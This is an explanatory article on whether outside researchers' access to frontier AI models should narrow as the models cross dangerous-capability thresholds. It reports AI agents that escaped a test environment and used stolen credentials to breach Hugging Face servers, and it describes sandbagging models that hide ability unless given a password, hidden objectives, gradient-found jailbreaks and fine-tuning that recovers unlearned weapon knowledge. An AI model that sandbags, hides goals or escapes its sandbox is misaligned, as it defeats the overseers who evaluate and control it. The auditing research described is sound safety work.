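# Whether outside access to AI models should shrink as the models become more dangerous

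## What are capability thresholds and levels of access, and why would anyone tie them together?

Outside access to an AI model is the ability of people who do not work for its developer to use it, test it or study how it works. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI keep their most capable models on their own servers, so they decide who can use a model and how much of it each person sees. The companies have also begun to sort their models by how much harm they could do. Under their published policies, a model with a dangerous enough ability gets stronger security and tighter limits on its use. Those limits can also restrict outside researchers, including academics, specialist testing organisations and government institutes. People disagree about whether they should, because the models that could do the most harm also most need independent checks.

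### How a threshold works

A frontier safety framework ("frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day) is a published policy in which a developer names the dangerous abilities it will look for and says what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR found that all twelve frameworks included restrictions on deployment, eleven included protection against theft of the model, and nine included capability thresholds.

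A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer says a model needs stronger protections. Biological weapons are the usual example. The developer begins with a threat model, an account of how the harm would happen. In one such account, someone with an undergraduate science degree wants to turn a known pathogen into a weapon but lacks the skill. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the matching threshold at an AI system that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential.

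To test Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, Anthropic ran trials of how much it helped novices, checked how far it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions, according to METR. The threshold describes an effect in the world rather than any single score, so people at the company have to judge from the tests whether the model could have that effect.

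If they judge that it could, a set of protections applies. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that scan questions and answers and block the dangerous ones. It exempts some trusted users from the classifiers, pays outsiders who find ways around them, and tightens security around the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model anywhere and, as Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) points out, may be able to remove any safeguards the developer trained in.

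The companies use different names for similar systems. Anthropic uses the term AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and the protections just described are its ASL-3. It introduced the levels in 2023 and modelled them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. At first an ASL could refer to a model as well as to its protections. From October 2024 it referred only to the protections, and today Anthropic uses the term only for protections already in place. For future models, it prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue about the risk, because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid.

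Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its biological one also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a model reaches it by giving people with low to medium resources enough help to raise the expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The company also sets a lower alert threshold to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. It recommends a security level for each critical capability level, using a scale borrowed from the research organisation RAND. For the biological threshold it recommends "2+", which can include background checks and dedicated teams to watch for insider threats. For a model that could fully automate the work of Google's own AI research teams, it recommends security level 4. In April 2026 the company added a lower tier, tracked capability levels, for harm that would be significant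 but not severe.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that High capability could widen existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. In biology, a High model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A Critical model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the engineering of one without a human once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it deploys a High model, but for a Critical model it needs them during development, even if it never plans a release.

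These documents change often. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Why a threshold affects access

A dangerous ability does harm only when someone, or the model itself, can use it. Most of what a developer does after a model crosses a threshold is therefore to restrict access. Classifiers limit what users can get out of the model, and security controls limit who can access the weights. Keeping the number of users small also protects against harm. When Google DeepMind estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards, it considers the scope of the release, reasoning that a small, private deployment may be much less risky than a public one.

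OpenAI tied access to a capability threshold when it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the model at Critical for cybersecurity, the first time the company had put any model at that level. Given the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI began releasing it to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed. But OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity functions, the part of Astra that crossed the threshold, for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI acknowledged that this also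 stops some agencies and businesses from finding and repairing their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The safeguards hinder researchers too. Someone who studies such a model through an ordinary account runs into them first and can learn little from a refusal about what the model could do without them. Developers have known for some time that testing may need an exception. The version history of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 plan for tiered access, under which the company would relax its safeguards for selected partners after vetting their trustworthiness and the benefit of their intended work, such as safety testing. Such a plan makes access depend on the person as well as the model, but it does not settle how much a vetted researcher gets to see.

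### How much an outsider can see

The idea that access comes in grades is older than most of the frameworks. Early arguments about releasing language models tended to consider only two options, publishing a model or keeping it closed. In 2022 Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, proposed a middle way called "structured access": the developer sets up "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user", which keeps the user from doing harm with the system and from getting around the restrictions by altering or copying it. Shevlane's definition is mainly about restricting users. A year later, in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) studied what access researchers need. They reviewed published safety research to see what access it had relied on, and they interviewed AI researchers, some of whom had dropped projects because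 they couldn't get access to a suitable model. Needs varied a great deal by field. Many tests of behaviour required only sending prompts and reading the answers, while work on how a model arrives at its answers often required seeing and changing its internals. Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API", a connection to the model with more functions than customers get, and open it at least to sufficiently trusted researchers on relevant projects. Their principle was to give each researcher the minimum access that the work needs, which for some work is extensive.

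People in the field now usually describe the depth of access, meaning how much an outsider may see and do, with three terms.

**Black-box access** lets an outsider send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but not see how it produces them. A tester can word the same dangerous question in hundreds of ways and record which versions get an answer. If the developer agrees, black-box access can also include a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Testing this version gives a far better idea of what the model can do than testing the public product.

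**Grey-box access** opens part of the inside. An outsider might fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on a set of technical documents and then check whether an ability appears that prompting had not brought out. Or the outsider might read the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word or piece of a word. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times will see no sign of it about nine times in ten, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is roughly 0.90. A tester who can have the model score a text written in advance needs no luck: multiplying the probabilities of the successive pieces gives the chance of that exact answer. (It does not give the chance of the same advice in other words, so some sampling remains necessary.)

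**White-box access** means full access to the model's activations and gradients, and freedom to fine-tune it. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. An outsider can search them for a pattern that goes with lying, or change them and see how the answer changes. Gradients show how small changes to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would affect its error on a given goal. An outsider can use them to retrain the model towards a goal they choose, for instance to see whether hidden behaviour appears. The developer can allow all of this without handing over the weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the outsider can work through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers, or can visit the developer's offices.

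The boundaries between these terms are not sharp. Access is grey-box if a tester can see a few activations and white-box if they can see them all, but a tester could see any number in between.

Charnock and colleagues, who define three levels of access, also separate access to the model from two other things an outsider needs. One is information about the model: what data the developer trained it on, what tools and instructions it runs with, what the company's own tests found, and what safeguards surround it. Without this information, a tester can easily misread a result. A model that fails to answer a dangerous question may lack the knowledge, or it may be following a hidden instruction not to answer, and the tester may be unable to tell which. Developers provide anything from full internal test reports to a bare assurance. OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict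 its own, which was useful, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

Evaluators also need time. In one to three weeks, they can mostly run tests they already have and find obvious problems. It takes longer to design new tests, build the software a model needs for a demanding task, and repeat failed runs. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had about a week. A few days of deep access may be less useful than it sounds, because the techniques that need deep access are generally slow.

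### Who the outsiders are, and the difficulty

Outside researchers differ in how they get access to models and whom they answer to. Unaffiliated academics choose their own questions and mostly use the access any customer can buy, usually after release. External evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test a model under an agreement with its developer. They often see it before the public does, on terms the developer heavily influences, and they may sign confidentiality agreements. Government institutes, of which the UK AI Security Institute is the best known, also test models before release but answer to a state. The trusted testers who get Astra's strongest functions are also outsiders with unusual access, but that access alone does not make them examiners of the model.

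Breadth of access is how many outsiders, and what kinds, get access. It can change independently of depth, although people often speak of "more" or "less" access as if the two were a single quantity. As models become more dangerous, breadth and depth could each increase or decrease, which gives four possible combinations.

| | Depth rises: each outsider sees more | Depth falls: each outsider sees less |
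|---|---|---|
| **Breadth rises: more outsiders get in** | Many people study the internals. Scrutiny is at its greatest, and so is the exposure to leaks and misuse. | Many people question a guarded model. They find visible faults, but the safeguards hide much of its ability. |
| **Breadth falls: fewer outsiders get in** | A few vetted people examine the model closely. Much depends on who they are and who chose them. | A few people question a guarded model. Outside scrutiny is at its weakest. |

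The biosafety rules that Anthropic used as a template belong in the bottom left, because a laboratory for the most dangerous pathogens admits very few people but lets them work on the pathogen itself.

Much of what makes an evaluation of an AI model good also makes a leak or misuse worse. A helpful-only version shows an evaluator what the model can do, but it would also help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack. The more dangerous the model, the stronger the reason to give such a version to fewer people, and to give each of them less access to it. But if both kinds of restriction tighten as danger rises, outsiders will examine the most dangerous models least.

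That would weaken the thresholds themselves. The protections take effect only after someone has found the dangerous ability, or at least failed to rule it out. One of the main benefits Charnock and colleagues expect from deeper access is fewer false negatives, where the ability exists but the tests miss it. A model whose dangerous ability goes undetected stays under the weaker protections meant for safer models, and its developer may release it in good faith.

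## What is the case for giving outsiders less access to more dangerous models?

The case for restricting outsiders rests on three premises.

1. Every person or interface with access to a model adds some chance that someone will leak it or misuse it.
2. A leak does more harm the more capable the model is.
3. The value of outside scrutiny does not grow as fast as that harm.

If all three premises are true, then once a model is dangerous enough, one more outsider adds more risk than the extra scrutiny is worth, and access should shrink. The first two premises are mostly right, with qualifications, but the third is much easier to doubt.

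### Does every outsider add risk?

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave access to a dozen launch partners and around 40 other organisations, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). A handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, quotes David Lindner, the security chief of a software firm, as saying that "it was bound to happen". Lindner thought that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access and that each additional person made a leak more likely.

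The leak also involved someone who had permission to use Anthropic's systems through a company that had hired them to evaluate Anthropic's models, according to passages of Bloomberg's report reprinted by the news site Slashdot. Bloomberg did not name the company, so it is unclear whether the work concerned safety. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a contractor.

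In February 2023, Meta sent its language model LLaMA to outside researchers it had approved, and the full model, including its weights, leaked through them onto a file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) attributes the leak to human and technical errors made worse by weak protections.

The two cases show that approved access can leak, but not how often this happens. Meta had handed over the files themselves, which an evaluator working through a developer's interface never receives. Neither leak is known to have involved an established safety evaluator such as METR, but this is only mildly reassuring because, as Hurel and colleagues point out, companies disclose few incidents. Charnock and colleagues call leaks by outside evaluators unlikely, but give no figures.

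A dispute at OpenAI shows how sensitive sharing information with evaluators has become, though nobody has accused an evaluator of leaking. In October 2026 the company said it had fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI's stated reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate an incident, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

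Employees can leak too, and many of them have deeper access than any outsider. Hurel and colleagues cite a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Outsiders may therefore account for a small part of the total risk. A researcher with an ordinary account adds almost no risk when the model is already sold to the public. The first premise matters mainly for unreleased models and for deeper access than customers get.

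### Which kinds of access carry which risks?

The paper by Hurel and colleagues is a detailed attempt to map these risks. A taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published it in May 2026. The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025, and the paper draws on 39 experts, including people from AI companies, evaluators and security specialists. Google supported the project, though the authors say their views are not necessarily Google's. The paper covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and leaves out access by regulators and law enforcement.

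They sort the risks into seven categories. Model theft covers both copying the weights and training an imitation on the model's answers. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how a developer built a model to build a similar one. Model manipulation changes the model itself, for instance by planting hidden behaviour, while a safety bypass, or jailbreak, gets around its safeguards without changing it. Accidental exposure can happen without an attacker. The last two are familiar from ordinary computer security. Credential compromise means someone steals a login, and access persistence means a login still works after the evaluation has ended. They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible result of these seven risks.

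A matrix then sets these risks against types of access. (The authors count six types in their summary and seven in the text, and the matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation results.) A "high" rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, and that an attack would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps significantly, and "low" that it contributes only a little or indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

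| Type of access | Model theft | Model manipulation | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries and reading outputs | Medium | Not rated | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Seeing training data | Not rated | Medium | Low | High |
| Seeing evaluation results | Not rated | Low | Medium | High |

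Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest type of access overall, and queries and evaluation results as among the least risky. But they still rate queries "high" for the risk of safety bypass, because someone looking for a way around the safeguards needs only to keep querying the model. Taking white-box access away from outsiders would not remove that risk.

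The ratings are expert judgements that the paper calls indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. The ratings describe how much a type of access would help an attacker, but not how often attacks happen or how useful that access is to an honest evaluator. So the matrix can help a developer choose protections, but it is not enough to decide whether to give someone access. The paper rejects a "blanket restriction". This is more notable because a developer paid for the work and other developers' staff took part, so one might have expected it to lean towards caution.

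### Does the harm from leaks outgrow the value of scrutiny?

Mythos is good evidence that leaks do more harm as models improve. In testing, it found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to The Next Web, and Anthropic engineers with no formal security training left it running overnight and had complete, working attacks by morning. Someone who stole this model to attack a bank would get far more help from it than from one that could barely write a program.

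How much more harm a leak does depends on what leaks. A developer can close a stolen account, but cannot recall weights once someone has copied them. The harm also depends on what attackers already have. Lindner suspected that China had already got hold of Mythos, in which case a further leak would add less. Lindner was guessing, and was also unsure how much of the model's reputed danger was marketing. The forum group's access seems to have caused no serious harm, according to Futurism, but that depended on who happened to get in.

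*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, gives some support to the third premise, about the value of scrutiny. The study collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and counted 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. Of these, 179 met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company had made public and linked to the finding. If companies do little with outsiders' findings, it is harder to justify taking risks to let outsiders find more.

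The companies may have fixed some of the problems quietly, and the study could not count those fixes. The study also draws a different conclusion, that the field needs formal procedures for responding to findings and following them up. Even if the figure is accurate, the argument has a gap. A poor response makes scrutiny less valuable for every model, but the third premise requires that scrutiny fall further behind as models become more dangerous.

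There is good reason to doubt that outside access should shrink as models become more dangerous, because the capabilities that make a leak more harmful also make a missed flaw more harmful. A missed flaw in a weak model may lead to an embarrassing answer. If a model can break into well-defended systems, a missed flaw in its safeguards could give thousands of customers the same help that a leak would give a thief.

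### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how much turns on this. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose 20 outsiders have deep access to a model for a year. Each has a 0.5% chance of causing a leak, and a leak does 100 units of harm. The model also has one serious flaw that its developer has missed, and each outsider has a 10% chance of finding it. Assume the chances are independent and that further leaks add no harm. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, so the expected harm from leaks is about 9.5 units. The chance that at least one outsider finds the flaw is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

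The developer can cut breadth by keeping only 5 of the 20 outsiders, with the same access as before, or cut depth by keeping all 20 but letting them only send queries. Suppose this limit on queries reduces each outsider's chance of causing a leak to 0.1% and of finding the flaw to 2%. A leak would then do 20 units of harm, because the developer can shut off a stolen account.

The last two columns show the expected harm from leaks plus the expected harm from the flaw. The expected harm from the flaw is the chance that nobody finds it multiplied by the harm it would do if missed.

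| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Chance of a leak | Expected harm from leaks | Chance of finding the flaw | Total harm if a missed flaw costs 10 | Total harm if a missed flaw costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 outsiders, deep access | 9.5% | 9.5 | 88% | 10.8 | 14.4 |
| Breadth cut: 5 outsiders, deep access | 2.5% | 2.5 | 41% | 8.4 | 26.1 |
| Depth cut: 20 outsiders, queries only | 2.0% | 0.4 | 33% | 7.1 | 27.1 |
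| Both cut: 5 outsiders, queries only | 0.5% | 0.1 | 10% | 9.1 | 36.3 |

When a missed flaw causes 10 units of harm, either cut reduces the total harm, and cutting depth reduces it more. Making both cuts is worse than making either one alone, because hardly anyone is left who could find the flaw. When a missed flaw causes 40 units of harm, either cut nearly doubles the total. Cutting breadth reduces total harm only if a missed flaw causes less than about 15 units, and cutting depth only if it causes less than about 17.

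Now suppose the model becomes ten times as dangerous, so that leaks and missed flaws both do ten times the harm. Every total in the table is then ten times larger, so the best arrangement stays the same. Greater danger is a reason to reduce access only if the harm from leaks grows faster than the harm from missed flaws.

The example does support some limit on the number of outsiders with access at any level of danger. Going from 20 outsiders with deep access to 35 would raise the chance of finding the flaw by about 10 percentage points, to 97.5%, but it would also raise the chance of a leak from 9.5% to 16%. Additional outsiders mostly find what others would have found anyway, unless they bring different skills and look for different flaws. The choice of outsiders therefore matters as well as the number.

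### Where secrecy helps most and least

The security argument is strongest for model weights. A leak is permanent, and outsiders can do most research without having the weights, since a developer can let them study activations or fine-tune the model on its own servers. Withholding the weights therefore avoids a lot of risk while reducing scrutiny only a little.

Helpful-only models are a harder case because evaluators learn a great deal from them, yet they are dangerous even through a simple query interface, since their answers may help someone commit a crime. This risk is a good reason to vet outsiders carefully and give access to only a few, but a much weaker reason to exclude them all.

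Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders who can fine-tune a model and examine its safety classifiers will learn which tricks get past the classifiers. A list of working tricks would be useful to anyone with an ordinary account, so it makes sense to keep it secret. But someone has to find the weaknesses before the developer can repair them. The developer can repair many of them, which makes the list much less useful to an attacker.

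Secrecy protects least against harm that comes from the model's own behaviour. In the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, a group of the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to get into the servers, looking for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News. This happened without any outsider leaking anything. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development, and that some of the worst risks of losing control may come while a company is using a model internally. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do this kind of evaluation from inside companies, but its argument does not depend on that interest. Keeping outsiders away may prevent a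 badly behaved model from spreading to other people's computers, but it does not make the model behave better, and it removes people who might have noticed the problem.

Hurel and colleagues mention this kind of misbehaviour but set it aside to focus on risks that people create. Their matrix therefore covers the dangers that come with access but not this one, which access could help to find.

### Can controls replace cuts?

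Critics of the security argument reply that a developer can make access safer without taking it away. Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual controls for weaponisation and for every risk on their list except model manipulation. To prevent theft, for instance, a developer could screen evaluators beforehand, let them work with the weights only in an environment from which nothing can be copied, log their sessions, and require them by contract to destroy data afterwards. Logins would expire automatically. Evaluators who found a dangerous ability would have to tell the developer within a fixed number of hours, and in return would get legal protection for research done in good faith. Developers would be responsible for all the technical measures and would share responsibility for most of the others with evaluators. The first recommendation in RUSI's summary of the paper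 is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

Some of these controls already exist. In August 2026 Google announced what it called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model, a version of Gemini Flash Lite. Normally either the evaluators show the developer their questions, which could end up in a later model's training, or the developer hands over its weights. In this pilot the questions and the weights both went into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that hides its contents even from the people running it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the questions came from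 unpublished sets belonging to the Singapore AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks.

An enclave of this kind protects the weights, where the case for secrecy is strongest, without reducing the number of outsiders with access. But the pilot tested a lightweight model against prepared questions, which is much simpler than letting researchers search through activations or retrain a model for weeks. Charnock and colleagues think such tools need to become more efficient and less burdensome before companies can rely on them at scale. Even the simpler controls take staff time, and companies may not have enough people who know how to run them. Controls must also cover contractors. According to The Next Web, the group that got into Mythos exploited the gap between Anthropic's security and that of a company Anthropic worked with.

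In the invented example, good controls could reduce the total harm. If they cut each outsider's chance of causing a leak from 0.5% to 0.1% without hindering the research, the total with 20 outsiders given deep access would be 3.2 units when a missed flaw does 10 units of harm, and 6.8 when it does 40. Both totals are lower than any in the table. But if the controls were so cumbersome that they halved each outsider's chance of finding the flaw, to 5%, the totals would be 5.6 and 16.3. For the more harmful flaw, that is slightly worse than having no extra controls.

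## What can outsiders not learn by only querying a highly capable model?

In the invented example, an outsider who can only send queries is a fifth as likely to find a serious flaw as one with deep access, but that ratio was a guess. Experiments since 2024 give a better idea of what outsiders miss by only querying, and suggest that some kinds of deeper access help much more than others.

### Why an unsuccessful search proves little

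Querying a model gives only a lower bound on its abilities, because the model may be able to do more than testers have seen. If a tester gets working instructions for a weapon, the model can clearly produce them, but a tester who fails has learned only that those prompts did not work in the time available. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to bad behaviour, since a model could behave worse than the worst that testers get from it.

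Outsiders who only query a model can miss some behaviours by chance. If a behaviour appears with probability p in each independent query, the chance of missing it in n queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is the general form of the earlier calculation for an answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts.

| How often the behaviour appears | Chance of missing it in 1,000 queries | In 10,000 queries | In 100,000 queries |
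|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | Under 0.01% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If customers send the model 100 million queries a day, a behaviour that appears once in a million queries will appear about 100 times a day. But a tester who sends 100,000 queries before release will probably never see it.

The same formula limits how common a behaviour can be if a tester never sees it. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. A tester who sends 10,000 queries and never sees the behaviour can say, with 95% confidence, that it appears less than about 3 times in 10,000. To claim a rate of less than 3 in a million, the tester needs a million clean queries.

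Querying a model shows how it will behave in use only if the test queries resemble the ones people will send. Some behaviours appear only in response to a particular phrase or situation, and a tester who never includes it won't see them, however many queries they send. Testers can't try every prompt either. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can receive 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of just 20 tokens, which, as Che and colleagues point out, is far more than the number of particles in the known universe.

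The gap between what testers see and what a model can do matters most near a capability threshold. Suppose a company decides that a model needs stronger protections once it can score 60 on some test, and that even with good prompting, the measured score can be up to 15 points too low. A model that scores 20 is below the threshold and one that scores 70 is above it, but the company can't tell which side a model that scores 50 is on. The gap is also probably wider for dangerous subjects than for harmless ones, because developers train models to refuse questions about dangerous subjects or to forget them.

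### The argument for looking inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) made the first full case that outsiders need more than queries. As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of closed models had received black-box access and a little background information.

Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system. Auditors can try only a few of the enormous number of possible queries, and their choice affects what they find. When they query a finished product, they also can't tell which part of it produced the answer. If the product refuses a dangerous request, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked an answer that the model would have given. In the second case, anyone who gets past the filter gets the answer.

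An auditor with access to gradients can search for weaknesses much more efficiently. The auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model furthest towards a harmful answer, instead of trying one wording after another. Some of the resulting prompts look like gibberish, and a person would be very unlikely to think of them. Withholding gradients from auditors does not stop attackers from using this method, because they already run gradient searches on openly available models and try the resulting prompts on closed ones. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way.

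Casper and colleagues also expected that studying a model's internals could give evidence that a flaw is absent, which is hard to get from queries. Their example is a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor with black-box access can compare the model's answers to conservatives and liberals, but has to hope that the examples are typical. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If that proves impossible, the model seems to have no internal record of the user's politics to base any flattery on.

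This white-box evidence is stronger than evidence from a handful of conversations, but it has a similar weakness. The auditor knows only that the classifiers tried so far have failed, and a better one might succeed.

The paper surveys techniques and does not measure how auditors perform with different levels of access. Later experiments have begun to.

### Changing a model to find out what it can do

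Che and colleagues tested whether modifying a model reveals abilities that prompting misses. They applied eight methods of "unlearning" to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. These methods train a model to lose its knowledge of one subject, in this case biology that could help someone make a weapon, and keep the rest. They saved versions at different stages of training and added one that other researchers had released, for a total of 65 models. Then they tried to recover the knowledge with eleven attacks. Five changed only the prompt, and six changed the model itself by removing some of its weights, disturbing its activations or fine-tuning it.

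The scores below are percentages of multiple-choice biology questions answered correctly. They cover the original model and the best version from four of the eight methods. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing removed | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
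| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting did best at removing the knowledge while leaving the model useful, but most of the knowledge was still there. A tester who could only prompt the model would have seen its score rise from 26% to 28% and reasonably concluded that the knowledge was gone. For every method that kept the model useful, at most 16 steps of fine-tuning on at most 128 examples recovered more than 30 percentage points. The one method that resisted fine-tuning had damaged the model so badly that it struggled to write fluently.

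The first row of the table suggests that the fine-tuning uncovered biology the models already knew rather than teaching them new biology, since the best change to the original model added only one point.

The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The comparison, if anything, favored prompting, because two of the five prompt attacks used gradients to find effective wordings, which a black-box tester could not do. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed its own attack, which most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

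A score measured after fine-tuning may be far too high as an estimate of what ordinary customers can get from a closed model, because they usually can't retrain it however they like. The score is still relevant to theft, since someone who stole the weights could retrain the model freely. Che and colleagues also argue that such tests help predict how well a model will withstand prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet, and they compare this to designing a building for several times the load it will carry. When they used some attacks to predict how a model would fare against the worst prompt attack, including attacks that change the model itself raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83, a modest improvement.

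All of these models derive from one small model, and larger ones may behave differently. *TamperBench* (2026) collects many such attacks and defences in one set of tools, so that researchers can compare them on the same tests.

### Looking for something hidden

In Che's experiment, the researchers knew what they were looking for, but an outsider examining a new model usually doesn't. Several groups have studied that situation with "auditing games", in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another tries to find it without being told what it is.

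In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game in which four teams looked for a flaw in a model. The flaw was a hidden objective to exploit errors in reward models, the automated scorers that rate a model's answers during training. Three of the teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with researchers from FAR.AI, a nonprofit, and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which scored below their real ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the red team had given two of them odd, harmless habits to attract suspicion. A blue team of similar size had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

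In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's activations for a pattern such as deception. It judged one of the five models correctly. It accused all three honest models of sandbagging and wrote that Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, was "the only model that should be deployed".

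The blue team had relied mainly on transcripts and prompts. The probes had given a strong and correct warning about Cedar, but they also reacted to harmless habits, such as a fondness for double negatives, and were no use on Oak, the other sandbagger. The team had no good way to tell whether the probes were picking up deception or something else, so it gave them little weight. This is partly why it lost despite having access to the models' internals.

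In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. For each test, it fine-tuned a model on a single correct answer and checked whether the score jumped. Cedar's did, and the team correctly concluded that Cedar was sandbagging. The team also cleared one of the honest models. But it had no time to try the method on the hacking exercises, the only test on which Oak was sandbagging, and it reversed its earlier, correct judgment of Oak. In the end, it judged two of the five models correctly.

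Afterwards, Taylor and colleagues found that a single example would have raised Oak's score on those exercises by 35 percentage points. The method restored the full performance of both sandbagging models on every test where they had held back. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, in one case by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so a higher score does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

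The reason for the low score may not matter much to a company deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The company needs to know what the model can do, and the method gets closer to the answer whatever the reason. But the reason matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the model is deceptive.

The method also needs a correct answer to train on. Taylor and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to write one for open-ended work such as scientific research. Training on other tasks is not a reliable substitute, because it did not change Oak's score on the hacking exercises. This is a serious limit near the highest thresholds, where the question may be whether a model can do something no person has done.

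### A result that points the other way

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for one country's interests, and trained them not to confess when asked. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

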